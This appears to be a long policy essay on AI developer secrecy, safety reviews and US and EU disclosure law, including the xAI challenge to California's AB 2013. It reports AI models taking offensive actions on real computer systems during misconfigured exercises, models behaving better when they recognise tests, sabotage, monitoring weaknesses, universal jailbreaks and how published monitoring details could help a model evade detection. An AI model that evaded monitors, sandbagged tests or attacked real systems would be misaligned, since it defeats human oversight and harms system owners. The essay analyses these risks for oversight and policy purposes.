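OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives clearer evidence of a reaction to a rival's progress. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, one of which, Navier–Stokes, asks whether the standard equations of fluid motion can break down. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the problems. It set a new internal model to work on all those still open, then concentrated on Navier–Stokes after early success with a related problem. A group of about 10,000 AI agents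 found a solution on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started.

The rumour was about Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. OpenAI later learned that they had solved a different problem, about the forced Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Secrecy had not kept OpenAI from hearing about the work, but it had left the company with an inaccurate account. OpenAI had therefore overestimated its rivals' progress and reacted to that estimate, much as the United States did when it overestimated the number of Soviet missiles.

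OpenAI says that both the rumour and a jump in its new model's performance prompted the effort. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster says instead that OpenAI already had a team on the problem and changed its focus after hearing of the pair's work. In both accounts, news of a rival's progress affected what OpenAI did within days. The episode supports the assumption that developers respond quickly to signs of progress, but not the further claim that they become less careful. It involved no safety warning, and OpenAI says it kept its usual safeguards in place.

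The dispute also raised doubts about whether outsiders can keep their own research secret from AI developers. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the central question as whether researchers can safely use these companies' tools for unpublished discoveries. OpenAI says neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. The company considers it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

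To test whether a safety warning makes a rival accelerate, researchers would need to compare the rival's later actions with its earlier training and release plans. They would also need to know which hazard findings laboratories had kept to themselves. Ding suggests having an oversight body or independent evaluator keep confidential, mandatory records of all such findings.

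## What secrecy hides from safety overseers

When a developer hides its methods and records from rivals, it usually also hides them from safety reviewers, such as regulators, independent evaluators like METR, and researchers with no ties to the company. Unlike rivals, who want to know how to build the model, these reviewers want to know whether the developer has good reason to call it safe.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an unusually detailed example of a developer's safety case. Much of it concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The argument rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment is unlikely, and that the company would probably limit the harm if it occurred. Each claim needs different evidence, and a reviewer who lacks some of it can misjudge the safety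 case.

### What a reviewer needs to know

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad intentions. Training can teach a model to leave those signs out if its reward depends on how its reasoning looks, which makes the check unreliable. A reviewer who doesn't know how the developer trained the model may then mistake the absence of those signs for evidence of good intentions.

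Developers seldom publish this kind of detail, but Anthropic's August report contains some of it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists several of the company's admissions, including that it had exposed models' reasoning to a good deal of grading pressure and had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run.

Test results are easier to find, but companies often leave out how they ran the tests. Suppose a developer reports that its model never sabotaged a task during testing. If the model sabotages a share *p* of tasks, the chance of seeing no sabotage in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that sabotages 45% of tasks would still pass five trials about one time in twenty. The same is true of a model that sabotages 6% of tasks over 50 trials, or 0.6% over 500. A reviewer who doesn't know the number of trials cannot tell how strong the evidence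 is. Even 500 trials may mislead if the model recognised them as tests and behaved better than usual.

Reviewers also need the raw results, because summaries can be wrong. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a staff survey to argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the survey summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and criticised the survey's small sample and question framing. METR still accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, but it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

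Safety overseers can be limited by their time and tests as well as by what developers disclose. METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Claude Mythos 5 before the model's release in June 2026. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated could solve, so the tests could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. A more confident answer would have required more information from Anthropic, more time and harder tests.

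Incident records show what models do outside planned tests. Companies publish some incidents voluntarily, usually in their own words, and a reviewer who sees only the company's account may accept the wrong explanation. In 2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation. But Anthropic found clear evidence in the environment that the model was on the real internet, and judged that its actions were consistent with it knowing this. When researchers edited the transcript to make the real setting clearer, the model still took offensive actions.

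Anthropic published that transcript so that others could build on its analysis. It had been less careful in a letter to Congress, which blamed the incidents on the misconfiguration rather than on misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin that includes the letter, along with the reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company later retreated from the letter, and Amodei agreed that it could have handled the matter better.

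A list of incidents is also hard to interpret without knowing how well the company looks for them:

total incidents = recorded incidents ÷ share that the company detects.

A company that records 12 incidents has had 15 in total if it detects 80% of incidents, and 60 if it detects 20%. A company with poor monitoring could easily publish a shorter list than one with good monitoring, and so look safer.

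Sometimes a company doesn't know that its own safeguards aren't working. In August Anthropic disclosed that its filters against bioweapon requests had been off for eleven months in one part of its operations, affecting 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), adds that the company had not previously noticed the gap and that the discovery worsened one of its past risk ratings. Reading the company's private reports would not have helped a reviewer find the gap, because someone would have had to test the filters.

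Finally, a reviewer needs to know which models the company uses internally. Public documents mostly describe released models, so the reviewer may assess a weaker model than the one the company already uses to work on its code. The August report did mention an internal "Model 2", somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The Next Web notes that Model 2 had not gone through Anthropic's full set of pre-release tests.

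### What METR saw in the August report

METR's review of the misalignment part of the August report shows how an evaluator can see more than the public. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the company's internal version, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. They described the review as relatively lightweight. METR had taken on the work before Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators.

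Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after the company's comments but kept all its conclusions.

Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the report's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

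The withheld examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring, the checks meant to catch models misbehaving inside the company, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Someone who read only the public report could therefore have reached the same overall rating as METR while trusting the monitoring too much. That mistake matters little while the models are too weak to cause a catastrophe even if monitoring fails, but it becomes dangerous as they improve. If a capable, misaligned model makes 100 harmful attempts, monitoring that catches 70 of them lets through six times as many as monitoring that catches 95. A reader who believes the monitoring catches 95 when it actually catches 70 will think Anthropic can safely use much more capable models than it can.

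The review is one organisation's reading of one document, and METR did not test the monitoring as part of it. A separate exercise gives some support to the doubts in the review. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

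Anthropic's August report also included a review by Claude. According to The Next Web, the review objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment, and argued that the company could have published an abstract version. A model's opinion of its developer's report is weak evidence, but readers at least learn from the objection that something important is missing. It is unclear whether the incident was one of the examples that changed METR's view.

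### A conclusion without its evidence

Redaction did more damage to a second METR project, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The public August report described the speed-up as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was consistent with the central estimate but hid how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was.

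METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), including a large amount of non-public data. But Anthropic redacted from the report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. It also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

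That is far better than silence, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's and Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to read it. Other experts, who could not see it, might have read it differently.

Some redactions hide little that matters to a report's conclusions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the danger from AI agents used inside those companies. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The amount of redacted text is therefore a poor guide to how much the public is missing.

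Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the public needs to see the evidence as well as the evaluator's verdict. There is no settled method for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI, so evaluators rely on scientific judgement rather than check a company against a standard. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that outsiders can catch a careless or overly friendly evaluator only if they can see what it relied on. Outside scientists also have less to gain than company staff from moving fast, so they might balance speed and safety differently.

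Cotra adds that developers learn about each other's safety practices mainly from public documents, because legal and social barriers make it hard to share details privately. But these documents rarely give enough detail for another company to copy a practice and find out whether it works. Cotra accepts that full transparency is impossible. METR itself did not publish its prompts or code when it investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face.

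### Models at work inside the company

Outsiders know least about the models that developers use in their own research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues, describes two risks of this. If such a model had unintended aims, it could misuse any access it had to the weights and to the systems that train its successors. A few people in the company could also use a powerful model for their own ends, with no outside oversight.

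In April 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed a list of what developers should disclose about models they use internally. Stix and colleagues had counted a model as internally deployed only if nobody outside the company could use it. Charnock and colleagues' proposal covers any model that does work important to the company's research or infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. A released model can also write faulty code or bad training data for the next model.

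| Subject | Examples of what a developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research ability, and how internal models differ from public ones |
| Use | Kinds of task, how long models work without human steering, and the share of changes to training systems that a human expert reviews |
| Safeguards | Monitoring methods, attempts to defeat them, and results of tests for misalignment |
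| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, and how the company responds to worrying behaviour |

Details of how a model is used would help outsiders judge how far an accident could spread. A model that suggests code for an engineer to check can do less damage than one that changes a training system for days without supervision. Charnock and colleagues also expect disclosure to improve behaviour, since employees tend to work better when they know an audit is likely. Outsiders could also compare the company's later claims with the published account.

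Developers have some good reasons to hesitate over disclosure. Details of how a company divides its computing could reveal its research strategy or expose a new model long before release. News that it had moved a lot of computing to internal research might also push rivals to do the same, as in the models of racing described earlier. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing only general summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. Their proposal would extend disclosures that some companies already make. OpenAI has said that its researchers used its Codex model to monitor and debug the training of later versions, and Anthropic has reported that staff became four times as productive, on average, with Mythos Preview.

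The proposal's list is based on reasoning, and nobody has tested whether it would reveal serious problems. Companies would still describe themselves, so a developer that overestimated its own monitoring could answer every question honestly and still mislead its reviewers. Summaries can also leave out important details, as in the August report. Calvin's criticism of Anthropic suggests another weakness in voluntary arrangements, since the company's "frontier compliance framework" contains no binding provisions on internal deployments. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

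### Why safety research may stay inside

Developers also keep some of their safety research secret. Much of it probably goes unpublished for ordinary reasons, such as the time it takes to write a paper or the small size of an improvement. The claim that companies deliberately hold back important safety work rests mainly on arguments in online forums and testimony from a few current and former employees, most of them unnamed.

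One argument is that safety attracts customers. Businesses want models that reliably follow instructions, so a developer with a better way to achieve this could gain by keeping it from competitors. Sceptics reply that customers will pay little for a lower risk of catastrophe, because that risk falls on everyone, whichever supplier they choose. If so, companies have the strongest reason to keep safety methods secret when those methods also prevent everyday failures, such as a model using a customer's computers for unauthorised tasks.

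Safety research can also make models more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model produce more of the kind they prefer. Researchers intended this method to make models follow human wishes, but it also helped turn language models into successful chatbots. Research on how people can supervise models at tasks too hard for them to check may also improve both safety and capability. A developer could sincerely worry that publishing such work would speed up the AI race, but the developer would also profit from keeping it secret.

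The risk of bad publicity also discourages disclosure. A company that publishes alarming test results may attract criticism that rivals avoid if they ran no such tests or kept the results private.

Researchers have given mixed accounts of how AI companies handle publication. A former OpenAI policy researcher said it had become harder over several years to get papers approved, especially those that raised a problem without offering a solution. Two Anthropic researchers gave a more favourable account of their company, saying that teams weigh the value of publishing against the effort it takes. Former DeepMind researchers told the *Financial Times* that the company had become wary of papers that made its Gemini models look less safe than competitors' models. These accounts do not show how much important work remains secret, or whether commercial motives are the main cause.

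Evidence from the self-driving car industry makes the commercial motive more plausible. Sandhaus and colleagues concluded in 2025 that companies were reluctant to share crash data partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. The incentive may be weaker in AI because, unlike self-driving car companies, AI developers have not had to show that their products are safe before selling them.

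If companies do withhold useful safety methods, much of the harm falls on the public, because the dangerous behaviour those methods prevent remains in rivals' models, which millions of people may use. Withholding a data filter, by contrast, mainly deprives rivals of a cheaper way to train models.

### When publication would make things worse

Some of the information that reviewers need shouldn't be public, because it would help people steal or misuse a model. Publishing a flaw before anyone has fixed it also gives attackers time to use it. This is why Anthropic initially gave only software makers the details of many vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found.

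Charnock and colleagues warn that descriptions of monitoring could help misaligned models as well as human attackers. A model that learns from public documents which actions its developer checks could use that information to avoid detection. Anthropic may therefore have had a sound reason to withhold evidence about weak monitoring, even though the omission gave the public too favourable a picture.

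Public summaries can avoid some of this conflict. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, includes companies' safety and security practices among the subjects that need more transparency and calls for independent checks of companies' safety claims. A developer could report that testers defeated its monitoring in 30 of 100 attempts without explaining how. That figure would correct the public's overconfidence but give an attacker little practical help.

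The conflict is often temporary, because a developer can usually describe a flaw once it has repaired it. For example, government testers in Britain and the United States privately examined non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards and found universal jailbreaks, methods of getting past a model's restrictions on many kinds of request. The companies used the findings to strengthen their defences. But some information, such as instructions for making a dangerous pathogen, never becomes safe to publish, even after the model is repaired.

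Commercial interests also explain some redactions. In its 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic said it removed text if publishing it would directly increase the risk of misuse, or would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. The company said it made the November redactions because the evidence could speed up other developers. That reason is partly commercial and partly about safety, because faster rivals might leave less time for precautions.

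For the pilot report, Anthropic showed METR the redacted passages and asked it to comment on whether removing them was appropriate. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) confirms that METR received drafts with and without the redactions. An evaluator with both versions can tell whether a passage labelled sensitive would help an attacker or only embarrass the company.

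## Laws that compel disclosure and the trade secret defence

A developer that publishes a risk report voluntarily can remove any passage it likes. A law can take that choice away, but in the United States the developer may argue that the information is its property. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation, and a trade secret loses its value as a secret once it is public. If a court accepts such a takings claim, the state must either compensate the developer or stop requiring the disclosure.

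Trade secrets also weaken disclosure laws before anyone sues. Legislators who expect a legal challenge often let companies omit trade secrets from their disclosures, and someone then has to decide what counts as a trade secret.

### Monsanto's pesticide data

The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1984. A company that wanted to sell a pesticide had to register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit data on its health and environmental effects. Monsanto said its data had cost more than $23 million to produce. In 1978 Congress let the agency publish much of this data and use it when judging rivals' applications, and Monsanto sued.

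The Court agreed that a trade secret can be property if state law treats it as property. Whether the government had taken that property depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What federal pesticide law said then | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No promise of secrecy | No |
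| From then until 30 September 1978 | The agency would keep data marked as trade secrets confidential | Yes |
| After that | The agency could use and disclose the data | No |

In the first period, ordinary trade secret law was not enough to protect Monsanto's data, because nobody in government had promised to keep it secret and the industry had long been regulated. In the last period, Monsanto knew the conditions and accepted them in return for the right to sell its products. The Court required only that those conditions serve a legitimate public purpose. Even for the middle period, Monsanto could not stop the disclosure and had to seek compensation afterwards.

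According to a footnote in the judgment, if publication reveals a product's harmful side effects and customers stop buying it, the company's loss does not count as the taking of a trade secret. The company loses money because the product is worth less to customers, not because it has lost an advantage over its rivals. By the same reasoning, a frontier developer could not demand compensation merely because a published incident record had frightened its customers.

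It is less clear how far a state can argue that a company accepted the rules by choosing to sell. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government defended a rule that made raisin growers hand over part of their crop as a condition of access to the market. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, holding that selling raisins is not a special benefit that government may grant on such terms, and distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides. A court applying *Horne* to AI would have to decide whether a language model is more like raisins or pesticides. The comparison with pesticides seems stronger for a law about dangerous capabilities than for one about training data.

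### The Penn Central factors

Most regulation restricts what owners can do with their property without seizing it. For these cases courts use the factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), in which the city had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower on top of it. A court considers:

- how much the rule costs the owner
- how far it upsets expectations on which the owner reasonably based its investment
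- the character of the government's action, including its public purpose

The railway company lost, partly because it could keep using the station as before. The factors have no fixed weights, so results are hard to predict. They are also hard to apply to trade secrets, because publishing a secret destroys it, while an owner who loses the right to build upwards still has the building.

### What AB 2013 asks for

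The main test of these doctrines in AI concerns California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires developers of generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. It applies to any system made available to Californians since January 2022, including free ones.

The summary must cover twelve topics. The developer must name the sources or owners of its datasets, say whether it bought or licensed them, and explain how they serve the system's purpose. It must describe the types of data and give the number of data points, either exactly or as a range. It must also state whether the data include copyrighted or other protected material, personal information, or aggregate consumer information. Finally, it must disclose whether it cleaned or modified the data and why, whether it used synthetic (computer-generated) data, when it collected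 the data, and when it first used them.

AB 2013 exempts systems used only for security, for flying aircraft or for national defence, but it has no exemption for trade secrets. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that the law doesn't say how detailed a high-level summary must be and contains no penalties of its own. California would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair competition.

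OpenAI and Anthropic have both published summaries of their training data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's summary lists broad groups of sources, such as public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. A rival could have guessed nearly all of this. If such a general summary satisfies the law, a developer can comply while revealing very little to its rivals or the public.

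### xAI's takings claim

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. The next day it published a limited summary of its own, which it said revealed no trade secrets. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop the state from enforcing the law against it while the case continued.

In its *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI claimed trade secrets in the sources and sizes of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them. It argued that rivals who learned the sources would immediately buy or collect the ones they lacked. But consumers judge a model by how well it works and could not use a description of the data.

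xAI's bolder takings claim was that AB 2013 is a taking "per se", which would make the *Penn Central* factors irrelevant. In 2021 the Supreme Court found such a taking in a Californian rule that let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year, because the rule took away the farmers' right to keep people out. xAI argued that the right to keep others out is the whole substance of a trade secret, and that compulsory publication therefore destroys the property completely.

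Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts that the trade secret defence will work and knows of no trade secret case won this way. A developer would have to show that the summary contains the secret itself, not just a clue to it. For example, if xAI had a new rule of thumb for choosing training documents, it could say that it filters its data without revealing the rule.

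The more conventional version of xAI's takings claim relied on *Penn Central*. xAI said disclosure would destroy the value of its secrets. It said it had begun building models in early 2023, when California protected such secrets and nobody had proposed AB 2013. It also said the law mainly helps competitors, which makes it look less like consumer protection and more like a transfer of property from one company to others.

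The best precedent for the trade secret defence is *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law. The law required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand and allowed officials to publish them. The lead opinion said that a state wishing to destroy valuable trade secrets must show "more than a possible beneficial effect". But the tobacco companies had to list every ingredient in order of quantity, which comes much closer to a recipe than a statement that an AI model was trained on public web pages and licensed text.

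Hattingh replies that outsiders can use the information. The dates of the data show where a model's knowledge may be out of date, and knowing the sources helps researchers judge whether test questions leaked into training or whether somebody could have planted harmful material. Google, however, has cited the risk of planted material as a reason not to name its sources. Hattingh also concedes that the public's interest is less obvious here than for food ingredients, and that disclosure to regulators might meet some of it.

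*Monsanto* supports California's position on expectations more than xAI's argument suggests. xAI's position in 2023 resembled Monsanto's before 1972, when general trade secret law existed but no official had promised that a regulator would never ask for the information. Monsanto lost for that period. xAI's claim is weaker still for Grok 3 and Grok 4, because it released them in 2025, after the governor had signed AB 2013, and so knew the conditions in advance. Its strongest argument concerns Grok 1, which it released in November 2023, because a company cannot decide to stay out of a market it has already entered.

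The Court stressed that pesticide makers had long worked under close regulation. AI developers in 2023 had not, which favours xAI. Hattingh, however, argues that nobody entering a new and largely unregulated field could reasonably assume it would stay that way.

### Why the court found the claim too abstract

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. He did not weigh the *Penn Central* factors, because xAI had not shown that the law would make it publish a trade secret.

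According to PPC Land's (2026) account of the order, xAI acknowledged that many AI companies use some of the same datasets, and argued that the differences between them are valuable. But it never alleged that its own datasets were unique, or much larger or smaller than its rivals', or that its cleaning methods were unusual. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's criticism of "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry".

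The motion shows what the judge meant. To explain why sources matter, xAI described a hypothetical developer that takes legal texts from less obvious websites than its competitors do. xAI didn't say it had done this or anything like it.

Courts make the same demand in ordinary trade secret lawsuits, and claims over AI models often fail to meet it. A company can usually show a judge confidential material under seal, without disclosing it publicly, and xAI itself pointed out that courts had issued orders protecting training data in other cases. Bernal also accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, so a more specific claim could still succeed.

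Another difficulty with xAI's takings claim was that nobody had yet asked the company for the information it wanted to protect. xAI said its summary of 30 December revealed no secrets, and California had not called the summary inadequate. The state had not promised not to enforce the law against xAI either, which was enough to give the company the right to sue. But the takings claim concerned a fuller disclosure that California might demand in the future. The more general the summary the law requires, the less likely it is to reveal a trade secret.

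### Why the speech claim came closer

xAI's second argument was that AB 2013 compels it to speak. The First Amendment protects a right to stay silent as well as a right to talk, even about plain facts, though not equally in every setting. American courts apply tests of different severity.

- Under strict scrutiny, the state needs a compelling reason and a law that closely fits it. Few laws survive.
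- Under intermediate scrutiny, which for commercial speech comes from the *Central Hudson* case of 1980, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- Under the lenient *Zauderer* test of 1985, a state can require factual, uncontroversial information about a product if the duty is justified and not too burdensome.

xAI asked for strict scrutiny. It relied partly on a 2024 decision in which the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, had applied that test to reports on how social media companies moderate content. It also accused California of trying to influence what models say by exposing data that the state considered biased.

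Bernal rejected the accusation. The phrase about biased data came from a trade union federation that supported the bill, not from the law's text or any legislator. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of this part of the order. Bernal concluded that the summaries are probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between products. For example, a customer might want to know whether a model was trained on particular medical data before relying on it for medical questions. Bernal therefore applied intermediate scrutiny.

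The judge said it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But evidence might later show that the summaries are of little use, or that California could have achieved its aim with a narrower law. xAI had therefore shown a "distinct possibility" of winning its free speech claim, but not the likelihood of success that an injunction requires.

The speech claim did better than the takings claim mainly because it doesn't depend on a secret, so a developer with no trade secrets could also make it. xAI had to identify property that it would lose before it could win on takings, but for the speech claim it only had to show that the law compels it to speak. California then had to justify the law, and it had not yet produced much evidence.

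The third claim, that AB 2013 is too vague to obey, did not persuade Bernal. xAI argued that it could not tell whether a "high-level summary" meant 100 words or 100 pages, and that the law never defines "dataset". Bernal replied that a precise list of topics follows the first phrase, and that xAI used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its own complaint. His order left some questions open, including whether the law covers all data used to develop a model or only the data used to train it.

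### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November 2026. It had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI, and no decision seems to have followed by early December. AB 2013 remains in force in the meantime. The appeal is only about the temporary injunction, so even a ruling for California would not settle whether the law is constitutional.

On appeal, the argument has been mostly about speech. xAI says California offered the court no interest beyond "consumer curiosity", which the court thought insufficient (MLex, *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court*, 2026). California answers that the information helps people compare systems and identify possible sources of bias, and that xAI still has not named a secret it would have to publish. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where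 the power to demand such information would end.

The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) filed a brief for California with 28 scholars and civil society groups. It compares the summary to a food label's ingredient list and asks for the lenient test. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a separate brief that also favours a relaxed standard.

Nine days before the hearing, the Ninth Circuit decided another case about compulsory disclosure. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court refused to block a rule requiring large companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and the energy they buy. But it found that rules about emissions elsewhere in their supply chains, and about the financial risks of climate change, probably violated the First Amendment. A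 training-data summary looks more like the first kind of report, because it consists of facts about the company's own product. The part on how the data further the system's purpose requires more judgement and may be harder to defend.

The Supreme Court may also change the law on both claims. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld, by two votes to one, an Oregon law that makes drug companies file reports explaining large price rises. Oregon can publish a trade secret from these reports if it decides that doing so is in the public interest. PhRMA, the trade association that lost, has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. In its petition, PhRMA (2026) says the appeals court held that drug makers can have no reasonable expectation of keeping such secrets. PhRMA may be overstating the ruling, but the second question listed in SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and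 Manufacturers of America v. O’Day* is whether companies in every "highly regulated" industry lack that expectation.

On 22 June 2026, the Supreme Court asked for the federal government's opinion on the drug companies' challenge to Oregon's law. *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* (Morgan, 2026) takes this as a sign that the justices are considering the case. Morgan opposes such laws and likens Oregon's to corporate espionage. xAI (2026) filed its own brief against the Ninth Circuit's approach. A decision for the drug companies would help xAI on both claims. A decision for Oregon might help California less on takings, because AI developers could still argue that their industry was not highly regulated when they built their models.

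### Laws that let companies leave secrets out

California took the other approach in SB 53, its law on catastrophic risks from frontier models, which also took effect on 1 January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce these risks, and a report with each new model. But they may redact these documents where "necessary to protect the frontier developer's trade secrets", or to protect cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

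New York's legislature passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The governor signed it that December on condition of amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. The original text gave officials more access than California's law does.

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". The European Commission's template sets the level of detail, so companies don't decide line by line what to redact. According to the recitals, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", partly to protect trade secrets. Providers must also give the EU's AI Office a fuller set of documents on request.

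| | Who decides what the public version leaves out? | Must the company give reasons? | Can officials see the full text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer | Yes. It must "describe the character and justification of the redaction", as far as the reason for secrecy allows | The developer must keep it for five years, but the law gives officials no express right to read it on request |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | The developer, within a list of permitted grounds that includes trade secrets | No | Yes, on request, "with redactions only to the extent required by federal law" |
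| EU AI Act | Mainly the Commission, through its template | No, if it follows the template | The AI Office can request the technical documentation and must keep it confidential |

SB 53 gives officials some information that the public never sees. Developers must report serious safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and large developers must also send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Both are exempt from the state's public records law. Under Article 78 of the AI Act, European officials may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for their work, so a company can dispute whether a request meets that standard before it hands over documents.

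### One dataset under three laws

Suppose a developer licenses three million unpublished laboratory reports from a publisher, then uses a secret filter to remove those that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The three laws treat these facts differently.

| Fact | AB 2013 | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The publisher's name | Public, if "sources or owners" means individual suppliers | No duty to disclose | Public summary says only that the developer licensed data of this type. The AI Office can ask where it came from |
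| Three million reports | Public, perhaps as a range | No duty to disclose | Public only within a very broad size band for all text. The AI Office can ask for the number |
| The use of a filter against pathogens | Public, with its purpose | Public if the filter is part of the developer's plan for catastrophic risk, unless it redacts this | The AI Office can ask for it |
| How the filter works | No express duty to disclose | The developer can redact it as a trade secret | The AI Office can ask about filtering methods |

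A rival would gain most from learning how the filter works, and none of the three laws clearly requires the developer to publish that. The publisher's name is the next most useful fact, because the rival could ask for the same licence. xAI fears this harm from AB 2013, and the fear is realistic unless the licence is exclusive. But it is uncertain whether AB 2013 requires the name, since OpenAI's summary refers only to partnerships in general.

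A safety reviewer would most want to know that the filter exists and how well it works, because a poor filter could leave the model able to help with a weapon. SB 53 and the AI Act both address that danger, but SB 53 also lets the developer withhold the evidence. In Europe the AI Office can ask for that evidence, and the public would have to trust the office to do so and to understand what it receives.

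### The dispute over exemptions

A disclosure law is much easier to defend against a takings claim if it lets companies leave out their trade secrets, because the state has then taken none of them. Hattingh expects SB 53 and the RAISE Act to be less vulnerable to such a claim than AB 2013, both for this reason and because preventing mass deaths is a stronger public purpose than informing consumers. Supporters can also argue that companies disclose more under a law with exemptions than under a stronger law that a court has suspended.

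A trade secret exemption does less to protect a disclosure law against a speech claim, because the company still has to publish the rest. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports lawyers' fears that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois, even though the case is about training data. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer for one of the groups supporting California, expected the state to win. A Ninth Circuit ruling limited to takings or vagueness would pose less danger to the other laws.

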